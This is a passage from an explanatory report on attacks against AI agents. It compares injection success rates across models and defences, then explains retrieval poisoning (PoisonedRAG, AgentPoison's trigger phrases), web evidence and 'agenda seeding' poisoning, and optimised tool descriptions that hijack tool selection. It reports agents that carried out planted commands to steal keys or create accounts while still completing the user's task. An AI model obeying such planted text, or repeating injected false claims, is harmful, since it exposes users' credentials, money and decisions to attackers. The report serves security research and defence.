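| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Google's defences outside the model were switched off for the Gemini models, and the researchers reached the open-weight models through hosted services. The table therefore shows what the models can do unaided, which is the right way to test whether training has taught them to rank their sources. Finished Gemini products have additional safeguards.

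The results are discouraging for six of the seven models. Gemini 4 Argon is a real improvement on its predecessors, and it resisted every scenario for 150 attempts when the weaker Gemini Flash models attacked it. Against an attacker as capable as itself, it failed 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and another 21 by the end of the attempt budget. Because further attempts kept succeeding, its 66% resistance rate would probably fall with a larger budget.

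Attackers also improve with practice. In the main experiment, their collection of strategies stayed fixed. When Argon, as the attacker, instead started with an empty collection and added each successful attack, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 150 attempts fell from 34% to 5%. Access to the target's reasoning also helped attackers, reducing Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to the Flash 3.8 attacker from 100% to 92%. This is a modest argument for vendors to hide the reasoning text.

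Argon was a better attacker partly because its agents were better organised. They checked the shared results more often and gathered sooner around promising ideas. Argon was also better at making the unwanted call look like something the user's task depended on. As with the README, the difficulty is that an agent has to carry out the intermediate steps a task requires, and a good attack looks like one of them.

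The table does not forecast how often real attacks would succeed. The search stopped at the first success, so the results show that a working text exists for a scenario, but not how reliably it would work again. The attacker also knew the exact task and could replay the same moment hundreds of times, whereas someone who plants a text on a public page has to guess what the agent will be doing when it retrieves the text. Hofer and colleagues found that one text can work across many tasks, which makes guessing correctly less important, but they tested smaller, older models than these.

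### Injections found on real web pages

Chen and colleagues, of Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, collected injection attacks that other people had written. Perplexity operates a browser agent, and 32,187 of the injections come from pages that a deployed agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Another 6,488 come from an earlier benchmark. The researchers kept each injection word for word, rewrote the page around it to remove personal details, and made a clean copy of every page for comparison.

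They then ran seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Each case began with the original injection. If it failed, one model reviewed what the agent had done and another revised the injection, for up to 64 attempts. A program checked the agent's answer, the state of a simulated environment, or both to decide whether the attack had succeeded.

| Target model | Original text | After adaptation | Adapted, goal was a false answer | Adapted, goal was a changed state |
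|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The original texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the adapted ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. The models' ranking also changed. Kimi K2 was among the hardest to attack with an original text and the easiest with an adapted one, so a low attack success rate with original texts can't be used to choose between models.

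The attacker's goal mattered most for the two most resistant models. Sonnet 5 gave a manipulated answer in about two in five cases, but took a manipulated action, such as altering a file or sending a message, in only about one in thirteen. For the Berlin agent, the manipulated answer would be recommending the wrong hotel, and the action would be booking it. The goal made much less difference for the weaker models.

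If a filter removed injections before the agent read them, the model's own resistance would matter less. But ordinary pages are full of instructions, such as to log in, accept the terms or contact support, and a filter can mistake these for attacks. Among the general-purpose models that Chen and colleagues asked to classify pages, GPT-6 Astra did best overall but still flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 kept false alarms below 5% but missed more attacks. A small detector trained on the researchers' paired pages did better than both. It flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML and 7.40% when the same pages were converted to Markdown, a plainer text format that agents often receive.

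The Markdown result matters because agents read web pages in different formats, and a detector tested on one format may perform differently with an agent that uses another. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.70% of attacks in its best format, and 87.68% when an attack counted as caught if the model flagged it in any of three formats.

### Long tasks at the command line

Nguyen and colleagues tested agents that work through a computer's command line rather than a browser, on 40 tasks such as debugging a program or deploying a service. They planted 56 kinds of attack in the source files, file names, configuration, archives and command output that the agent reads. The attacks had plainly harmful goals, such as stealing keys, creating administrator accounts and poisoning the source from which a project installs its packages.

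Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without added defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the transcripts, and 15.4% when automatic checks looked for concrete traces such as a changed credential. The language model's figure is probably too low, because it tended to miss compromises that human reviewers found in a sample they labelled.

The attacker did not revise these texts, yet they succeeded far more often than the fixed message in Reflection AI's test. This is partly because the models tested range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and include several small ones, so the average doesn't describe the current frontier. The setting probably contributes too, since project files are full of legitimate commands and an extra one is hard to tell from a setup step. GPT-5 often carried out the planted instructions as though they were prerequisites, and it finished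 the user's own task in 94.3% of attacked runs. A user who saw the job done would have had no reason to look further. No model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant. The attack success rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. The study's lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is an artefact of a spending limit that cut those runs short, in some cases presumably before the attack could take effect.

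The software around the model had a large effect on whether attacks succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple test program and replayed them, with the same model and task, in the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of that drop is expected, because every attack had been selected for having worked once and a lucky success may not repeat, but a success rate measured in one program still can't be transferred to another.

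Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences, on a selection of tasks and attacks where undefended agents failed 58.2% of the time. Telling the model in its instructions to ignore commands in retrieved content reduced this to 14.3%. Yang and colleagues' survey credited delimiters around each piece of outside text with neutralising a prompt worm, but in these tests delimiters only lowered the failure rate by 32.5 percentage points, to about 26%. Two off-the-shelf safety classifiers left the rate near 44%. Paraphrasing the retrieved text before the model read it helped on average but raised the failure rate for two of the models.

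With the stronger instructions, Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 percentage points fewer of its ordinary tasks, while other models completed more than before. Reflection AI's policy prompt also reduced successful attacks. On the first set of tasks, it lowered the attack success rate against Inkling 1T, the most susceptible model in that test, from 43.4% to 1.1% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. A paragraph of instructions is easy to add, and there is little reason to leave it out. But in both studies the attacker never saw the defence or revised the text to get around it. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues examined had also appeared effective under those conditions.

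### Why the figures disagree

Almost none of Reflection AI's attacks on Kimi K3 succeeded, but 99% of Google DeepMind's did. Both results can be right, because an attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, what the attacker is trying to achieve and which defences are running.

| Test | Attempts per case | Attacker's goal | Defences outside the model | Attacker's success |
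|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | One fixed message | Malicious, such as forwarding a security code | None added | 0–0.2% of episodes |
| Chen and colleagues, original texts | 1 | False answer or changed state | None added | 0.49–4.00% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, adapted texts | Up to 64 | False answer or changed state | None added | 30.66–95.41% of tasks |
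| Nguyen and colleagues | 1 | Plainly harmful | None added | 19.6% of runs on average |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Up to 320 | Harmless but unrelated | Switched off for Gemini | 34–99% of scenarios |

The effect of the number of attempts is the easiest to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and 150 attempts, that is 78%. Real attempts aren't independent. The figure is lower if no injection works in some scenarios, and higher if the attacker learns from failures. The success rate per scenario can still be much higher than the rate per attempt for the same model. When Gray Swan's automated attacker had up to 200 attempts at each scenario against Reflection AI's Beam model, few individual injections succeeded, but in most scenarios a persistent search could still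 find one that worked.

The effects of goals and defences are harder to separate, because studies tend to change several things at once. Kurakin and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash under two sets of conditions. With harmless goals, no outside defences and 150 attempts, the attacks succeeded in about 89% of scenarios. With AgentDojo's malicious goals, Google's outside defences switched on and only 25 attempts, they succeeded in 6 of 80. The second result is much closer to what a customer would experience, though 25 attempts is few for a determined attacker. These two results don't show how much of the difference is due to the defences.

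System cards, the reports that vendors publish about a model's abilities and safety, show the same spread. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's card. Both figures are for the same model, so the difference shows the effect of the safeguards, though Anthropic both built and tested them. In a test on coding tasks that allowed 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, released in June, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

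OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 gives separate failure rates for attacks from users and attacks through tools. When the attack came from a user trying to override higher-ranked instructions, the Sol version failed about 0.05% of the time. When it came through a tool, the average failure rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports. Ranking sources seems to work much better against direct attacks from users than against planted documents. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, its self-play attacker. If the company also trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, an attacker using different methods might succeed more than 0.05% of the time.

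The probability that a particular agent will be compromised depends not only on these percentages but also on how often the agent encounters planted text and how much effort the attacker put into writing it. An agent that opens email from strangers can be much more likely to be compromised than one that reads only its own company's handbook, even if both run the same model, with the same score on its system card.

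## How an attacker's document gets retrieved

In the tests described so far, researchers placed the attacker's text where the model would read it. Real attackers have to get the agent to retrieve it. A search for Berlin hotels may match thousands of pages, but the travel agent reads perhaps five. Only those five pages affect the booking, so anyone who can influence the search ranking can choose part of what the agent depends on.

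### Ranking by similarity

A search of a private document collection usually compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the query and the documents. A trained model, the encoder, computes them so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Each list can be drawn as an arrow, or vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. For a query vector q and a document vector d, it is

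cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where q · d, the dot product, multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The value is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. Many systems use the dot product alone, which gives the same number when all vectors have length 1. The retriever scores the documents against the query and returns the k highest, a step called top-k selection.

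Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show what an attacker can do. Suppose the query has the vector (1, 0), k = 2, and an attacker adds a third page to a collection of two genuine ones.

| Page | Vector | Similarity to the query | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine page A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| Genuine page B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 2 | 3, not retrieved |
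| Attacker's page | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | – | 1 |

All the vectors have length 1, so each similarity is the page's first coordinate. The attacker's page ranks first and displaces page B, which might have contradicted it. Nobody altered a stored file, so pages A and B would pass a hash check. The score measures how closely a page matches the query in subject and wording, so a false page about Berlin hotels can score as well as a true one.

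### From nonsense passages to plausible ones

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, showed that a single passage can rank highly for many unrelated questions. They called the attack corpus poisoning. Given a set of sample questions Q, the attacker looks for the passage a that maximises the average similarity

(1/|Q|) Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a),

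where the sum runs over the questions q in Q, and E_q and E_p are the encoders for questions and passages. The search starts from an ordinary passage and replaces one token at a time, using the encoder's weights to estimate which replacement will raise the score. After 5,000 steps the result is mostly gibberish, but gibberish whose vector lies close to those of many questions.

One such passage reached Contriever's top 20 results for 84.2% of unseen questions in Natural Questions, a standard test set. Contriever, which is trained without labelled pairs of questions and answers, was unusually weak. On the other four retrievers in the main test, a single passage reached the top 20 for at most 2.4% of questions, and it took 500 passages to reach half of the questions on every retriever. Passages tuned on one of these retrievers almost never worked on another, and they failed completely against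 BM25, an older method that ranks documents by shared keywords.

A high rank alone doesn't give the attacker control of the answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question from retrieved passages. They set out two conditions that a malicious text must meet:

- Retrieval condition: the text must be among the top k results for the target question.
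- Generation condition: once the model has the text in its context, it must produce the attacker's chosen answer.

The attacker's text must rank high enough to be retrieved and must also lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. These conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question would rank very high but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore join two parts end to end, written as P = S ⊕ I. The second part, I, is a short false passage, written by a language model and tested until it produces the chosen answer. The first part, S, makes the text rank high. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself as S. In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the false passage states that Tim Cook has left Apple to become OpenAI's chief executive.

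The researchers inserted five texts for each target question into a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the retriever returned five passages. The results on Natural Questions show why both parts are necessary:

| Inserted text | Attacker's share of retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Nonsense passage, as in corpus poisoning | 99% | 1% |
| False passage alone | 48% | 69% |
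| Instruction to give the chosen answer | 73% | 62% |
| Question and false passage together | 96% | 97% |

The 97% success rate depends on a set-up that is generous to the attacker, who supplied as many texts as the retriever returned and could fill every place. When the retriever returned 50 passages, about nine in ten of them genuine, the attack still succeeded on 41% of questions in HotpotQA, a test set that requires combining several facts. Against a simple agent that wrote its own search queries, it succeeded on 52% to 72% of questions, depending on the test set. The tests used models from 2023 and earlier, and current models may weigh conflicting passages better.

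Later accounts of PoisonedRAG give unreliable figures. Yang and colleagues, for example, say the attack succeeded 70% of the time when 0.1% of the collection was poisoned. In PoisonedRAG's main experiment, it succeeded 97% of the time with five poisoned texts among 2.7 million, or about 0.0002% of the collection.

Attacks have since come to require less effort and become harder to spot. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier methods. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) returns to nonsense passages, but makes them statistically closer to natural text. Its method is fast enough that defenders can also produce such passages in bulk and train the retriever on them. In preliminary tests, this training reduced the attack's success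 without harming ordinary retrieval.

### Poison that waits for a trigger

PoisonedRAG targets particular questions, whereas *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) targets any request that contains a chosen trigger phrase. The agents it attacks look up records of similar past tasks and use them as examples. The attacker adds a few records whose keys contain the trigger and whose solutions contain a harmful action, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent.

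The attacker optimises the trigger rather than the records. One part of the objective moves requests containing the trigger away from ordinary requests in the embedding space, and another moves them closer to each other. In the two-dimensional example, this would be like finding a phrase that moves any query to (0, −1), where the only stored records are the attacker's. Requests without the phrase still retrieve genuine records, so the agent seems to work normally.

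The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, and surveys repeat that figure. In the detailed results, 81.2% is the share of cases in which every retrieved record was poisoned. The agent then produced the target action in 59.4% of those cases, and the attack had its intended final effect in 62.6% of all cases. Both of the first two steps happened in only about 48% of all cases, so some of the final effects must have had other causes, perhaps including the agents' ordinary mistakes. One of the question-answering agents was right only 47.5% of the time without any attack.

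AgentPoison needed only 20 poisoned records among 23,000 for the driving agent, and 4 poisoned passages among 10,000 for the question-answering agent. The trigger is harder to arrange because it has to appear in the user's request, so the attacker must either write part of that request or persuade someone to use an odd phrase. AgentPoison is therefore a greater threat to an agent that builds its queries from forms or emails written by strangers than to a traveller typing their own request.

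### Searching the live web

Attacks on stored collections usually assume that the attacker knows the question, can study the retriever, and faces a single round of retrieval. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Deep Research Agents* that none of these assumptions holds for agents that research a topic on the open web. The agent writes and rewrites its own queries, a commercial search engine ranks the results, and there may be dozens of rounds. A new page by an unknown author might never appear in the results.

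An attacker can add text to a page that already ranks well instead of trying to get a new page to rank. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source research agents. Sites where anyone can post supplied 17% to 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved, and the same few pages came up repeatedly. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

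The researchers then simulated an attack by intercepting the search results. Whenever the most frequently retrieved user-written page for a topic came up, they added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to its search snippet. They recorded how often the page came back at all (E) and how often the report mentioned the invented name (M). No report mentioned it without the page having come back, so

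P(M) = P(E) × P(M | E).

These factors correspond to the retrieval and generation conditions in PoisonedRAG.

| Agent | Altered page retrieved, P(E) | Name mentioned once retrieved, P(M given E) | Name mentioned in all runs, P(M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract describes the middle column as the share of generated reports that cite the text, and Luo and colleagues repeat that description. Between 22% and 37% of all reports named the invented product, which is still a large share for one short comment.

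Several features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The researchers picked the target pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider would have to approximate with ordinary searches. They posted nothing, so no moderator could delete the comment. The topics were also ones where people rely on each other's advice. In a follow-up with a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist. Moderators of supplement forums had told the researchers that people were already trying this kind of attack.

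User-written sites made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues did not attack either system, because that would have meant posting false claims on the real web.

An agent's repeated searches can help or hurt the attacker. Luo and colleagues describe two studies that show this. In Breadcrumbing, follow-up searches diluted the effect of a single planted page, but an attacker who could add one result to every search did much better. In KidnapRAG, a first document attracts the agent, a second leads it to rewrite its query, and a third supplies the false evidence. The third document only has to match the query that the second one suggested, not the user's question.

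### False facts without commands

The text added to those web pages made a claim about a product and contained no instructions. The agent repeated the claim because its job is to report what sources say. Unlike a hidden instruction, a false claim can work even if the model treats the page strictly as data. A false claim on a web page that the conference hotel is closed for renovation would be enough to make the Berlin agent move the booking.

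Training a model to ignore commands in web pages does not protect it from pages that mislead without commands. Lazy Grounding, a study cited by Luo and colleagues, found that even accurate evidence, when distracting, lowered search agents' accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average.

In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake reviews and rankings of it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations, according to Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They reproduced the attack under controlled conditions with 72,039 real web pages and 770 poisoned ones promoting invented brands. In one version, the poisoned pages only stated the promotional claim. In a second, they worked it into buying guides and rankings, and in a third they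 added fake certificates, test reports and user ratings. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions under each version. The table gives results for four of them, counting only cases where the agent had seen an invented brand. Even a mild endorsement such as "worth considering" counted as a success for the attacker.

| Model | Bare claim | Claim in a guide | Fake corroboration | Fake corroboration, with a warning prompt |
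|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 50.0% | 60.9% | 39.1% |

These fixed texts succeeded far more often than the fixed injections in the browser tests, which worked on at most 4% of tasks. The comparison is loose, since recommending a dubious bracelet is a smaller failure than sending a stranger's email. But it suggests that training against injections has done little to help agents resist false claims.

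The prompt warning agents to be cautious about poisoned evidence helped Kimi K3 a great deal and GPT-5.6 Sol very little. Across all ten agents, the share of runs in which the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and read a new, genuine page rose from about 2% to 17%, so most runs still included no real check. The prompt added an average of 1.8 tool calls and about a quarter more tokens per question, and every model's answers became slightly less useful.

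Luo and colleagues tested a subtler manipulation, which they call agenda seeding. The attacker invents a criterion for comparing products and leaves the agent to apply it. For instance, a hotel's owner might publish pages about a made-up "conference access score" on which that hotel does best. An agent that reads about the score may then search for it and find more of the owner's pages. Over 3,520 simulated research runs, agenda seeding made the attacker's choice the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Planted instructions and ordinary promotional text had almost no effect with the same budget. Neither injection filters nor a defence that keeps the agent's searches close to the original question stopped agenda seeding.

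### Filtering what comes back

The simplest filters flag odd text by its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage. Gibberish scores high, so these filters suit the nonsense passages of 2023 but not fluent lies. When Zhang and colleagues compared 300 poisoned snippets with 300 genuine ones, the poisoned text had lower perplexity. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would have kept the advertisement and discarded real people's posts.

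Zou and colleagues tried rewording the question before the search, so that a malicious text built around the original wording would match less well. On Natural Questions, this lowered the attack success rate only from 97% to 87%. Removing exact duplicates made no difference, because each malicious text was worded differently. Adding keyword search would help against passages tuned to one encoder, but probably not against a text that begins with the user's question and so contains all its keywords.

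A language model could screen every result for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would require 33% to 61% more model calls, or 7% to 11% more if it screened only user-written pages. They did not test how well the screening would work. False alarms would reduce coverage, since an honest recommendation and a paid one can use the same words.

Another approach is to compare passages with each other. RobustRAG, a method that Luo and colleagues review, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. It can guarantee a correct result if the number of poisoned passages stays below a limit. In the two-page example, the attacker controls half the evidence, so the clean passages have no majority. A larger k makes it harder for the attacker to gain a majority, but an attacker with many pages can still do so. The guarantee also covers only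 one round of retrieval, while a research agent retrieves repeatedly and bases its next query on what it has just read.

### Restricting and labelling sources

A company can limit who may write to its own document collection without losing much coverage, because the agent can still read everything there. On the open web, it can only limit what the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues stopped their attack on one of their agents by blocking eight platforms that host user-written content. The agent then retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question, down from 12.5, and didn't search further to make up the difference. The average quality score dropped only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

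The researchers caution that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes, so those figures may make blocking look better than it is. The score would barely change if answers lost first-hand accounts, which are often the reason to consult a forum about cancelling a contract or choosing a restaurant. Blocking also does nothing about other sites that an attacker can edit or create. Ranking sources by reputation has a related weakness, because text that an attacker adds to a respected page is ranked by that page's reputation.

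A stricter list of approved sources protects an agent better but excludes more useful information. The Berlin agent could book through three approved travel companies and never read a blog. It would miss any hotel those companies don't list, which most employers would accept, but a research agent with a similarly short list would miss much more.

Provenance labels show the model where each piece of information came from without removing any pages, so no coverage is lost. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the labels did not reduce the quality of the research. They reduced agenda seeding until the attacker spread the same bait over several sites, because a label can show that three claims come from three addresses but not that one person wrote them all.

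Citations similarly let a human reader check whether a source supports the report's claim, but not whether the source is true. The reader may not see the same page as the agent, since a website can recognise an agent's requests and show it different text. Search spammers have long used this technique, called cloaking, against search engines. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues analysed had examined its use specifically against research agents. Saving a copy of each page as the agent received it would at least let an investigator compare it with the page a person sees.

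## How an agent picks a tool, and how the choice is manipulated

The methods that find documents for an agent can also find tools. Suppose the Berlin agent can use several thousand tools from outside suppliers. Their descriptions would take up too much of the context window, so the program shows the model only a few for each task. Capability resolution then has two stages, which Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, write in this form, with q for the task and D for the full set of tool descriptions:

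1. Retrieval: D_k = Top-k(q; D). A retriever compares the task with every description and keeps the k most similar ones.
2. Selection: E(q, D_k) = d*. The model E reads the task and the k descriptions, then outputs the name of one tool, d*.

The program calls whichever tool the model named. An agent with a dozen tools, such as Velida's health-records agent, can skip the first stage because the model can read all the descriptions at once. Both stages rely on text about a tool without checking its code, and an outside tool's supplier writes that text.

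A package manager that installs from a lockfile doesn't compare descriptions, so a rival package can't replace the pinned file by having a more appealing one. A retriever, by contrast, returns the k closest descriptions even when none is close. The model may still decline to use any of them, but the procedure doesn't guarantee an error when the right tool is missing.

### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

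People who call this choice probabilistic may mean one of two things. The first is random sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program usually draws one according to those probabilities, so the same request can lead to different tools on different runs. Developers can switch this off with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Small variations may remain, and *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) mentions some even with the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero.

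The other meaning is sensitivity to wording. Changing a few words in the request or in a description can change which tool the model is most likely to pick, and greedy decoding doesn't prevent this. Sneh and colleagues found strong preferences even when nobody was attacking the agent. The model selected two identical tools at drastically different rates when the only difference was whether their names ended in "1" or "2". One of their models, Qwen 2.5, also strongly preferred whichever tool came first in the list.

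*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures both effects in a related task, naming the packages that a piece of code needs. With ordinary sampling, 24.7% of the Python packages that eight models named did not exist. Greedy decoding removed the variation between repeated runs, but 19.3% of the names were still invented, so most of the errors did not come from random sampling. Greedy decoding also makes errors repeatable, which helps developers find them but also lets attackers rely on them.

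### From one task to five

Suppose an attacker's hotel tool is already in the Berlin agent's library. For a typical hotel request, it has a 0.9 chance of reaching the shortlist, and once there, a 0.6 chance that the model chooses it. The chance that the agent uses it for a given task is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Over five independent tasks, the chance that the agent uses it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.54)^5 ≈ 0.98.

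Once may be enough, if the tool receives a credit card number the first time it runs.

Real tasks are correlated, though, because employees of one company ask for hotels in similar words and the same model chooses from the same library each time. In the extreme case of five identical requests with greedy decoding, the model makes the same choice every time, so the chance of at least one selection stays at 54%. Most companies would fall between this case and full independence. Suppose the attacker's chance per task is 90% at half of the companies and 18% at the other half, because their usual phrasing differs. The average is still 54%, but the chance of at least one selection in five tasks is nearly 100% in the first group and about 63% in the second, which averages to 81%.

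Correlation between tasks matters less to an attacker with many potential victims. The expected number of selections in five tasks is 2.7 under all of these assumptions, and an attacker who publishes one tool for thousands of companies may care more about the total number of selections than about any one company.

### Searching for a description that wins

The attacker controls the text of one description, d_t, and wants the two stages to end at that tool however the user phrases the request. For m phrasings q₁ to q_m, the attacker looks for the d_t that maximises

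(1/m) Σ 1[E(q_i, Top-k(q_i; D ∪ {d_t})) = d_t],

where the bracket counts 1 if the model picks the attacker's tool and 0 otherwise. The result is simply the share of phrasings for which the attack works.

An outsider cannot compute this, because they have no access to the company's library, retriever or model. In ToolHijacker, an attack by Shi and colleagues, the attacker instead builds an imitation with its own retriever, model and small set of tools. The attacker generates five sample requests, searches for a description that gets the attacker's tool chosen in the imitation, then publishes it and relies on it also working on the real system.

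As in PoisonedRAG, the first part of the text gets it retrieved and the second influences the model. Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on one task with GPT-4o. With the first part alone, the tool always reached the shortlist, but the model chose it only 5% of the time. With the second part alone, the tool reached the shortlist for 65% of requests and the model chose it for 63%. With the complete description, the tool always reached the shortlist and the model chose it 99% of the time.

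The main experiment covered eight models and two tool libraries, with seven tasks per library and 100 phrasings of each task. The attacker added a single entry to the library in each case. Against GPT-4o, the version of the attack that needs no access to any model's internals succeeded for 96.43% of requests when the library had 199 tools and 85.14% when it had 9,650. Across all eight models, the same version succeeded between 77.57% and 99.71% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current frontier models.

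Making the shortlist shorter didn't help much. On the task that Shi and colleagues examined in detail, when the shortlist held only one tool, that tool was the attacker's 89% of the time, which left the model no alternative. Fine-tuning a model to keep instructions separate from data didn't help either. The attack succeeded 99.71% of the time against StruQ, one such method. This is not very surprising, because the model can't choose a tool without relying on the tool descriptions.

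### Five tools that do the same job

Sneh and colleagues assumed a different kind of attacker, an ordinary supplier who wants more business. For each of ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and checking email addresses, they found five real, interchangeable services. An unbiased agent would use each service about 20% of the time. The supplier could see the rival descriptions, some sample requests and its own usage statistics, as a seller on an online marketplace might. A language model rewrote the name and description of the supplier's tool, then revised them based on the change in selection rate, for up to ten rounds.

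For comparison, the researchers also added the same few sentences to each description, claiming that the tool was effective, popular and well maintained. They then tested a defence in which a model rewords every description in a neutral style before the agent sees it.

| Model | No attack | Optimised text | Fixed sentences | Optimised text, reworded | Fixed sentences, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
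| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 48.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% | 63.3% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% | 27.2% | 20.4% |

The fixed boasts beat the optimised text on five of the six models, even though the optimised figures are the best of ten rounds. Optimisation helped more once the rewording defence was running, because the defence removed most of the boasts' effect but left much of the optimised text's advantage. When the attacking model optimised its text against the defence, the text's selection rate on DeepSeek recovered from 48.6% to 59.7%.

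All five services in each group were real and did the job, so a successful attack here costs rivals some revenue but may not harm the user. Sneh and colleagues compare it to search engine optimisation. Because honest suppliers also have a reason to write promotional descriptions, a filter for malicious tools that treats promotion as a sign of malice would remove many legitimate ones.

### Descriptions that look ordinary

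A description full of commands to choose a particular tool is easy to spot, and some agents show the description to the user before they run a tool. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, therefore added a condition to the search. The malicious description d_t has to stay close to the description of the honest tool it imitates, d_b:

maximise the chance that the model picks d_t, subject to Δ(d_t, d_b) ≤ η,

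where Δ measures the difference in meaning and η is a small limit. In practice, their method doesn't enforce this limit directly. It starts from variations on the honest description and favours fluent text, as measured by perplexity. One model rewrites the description, guided by examples of earlier versions that worked and failed, while another plays the part of the agent. The search takes about four and a half minutes per tool.

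In October 2026 tests where the agent chose among 10 to 20 tools, the attack succeeded in 83.23% of cases on average. Descriptions tuned on Llama 3.3 70B also worked on models not used in the tuning. On the researchers' own set of tasks, the success rate was 92.13% against GPT-5 and 75.18% against the newer Qwen3.8. The attack succeeded 75.88% of the time when three legitimate tools could do the job instead of one, and 95.03% of the time when three malicious tools competed with one legitimate tool. An attacker can get several malicious tools in front of an agent fairly easily, since connecting to an MCP server adds all of that server's tools at once.

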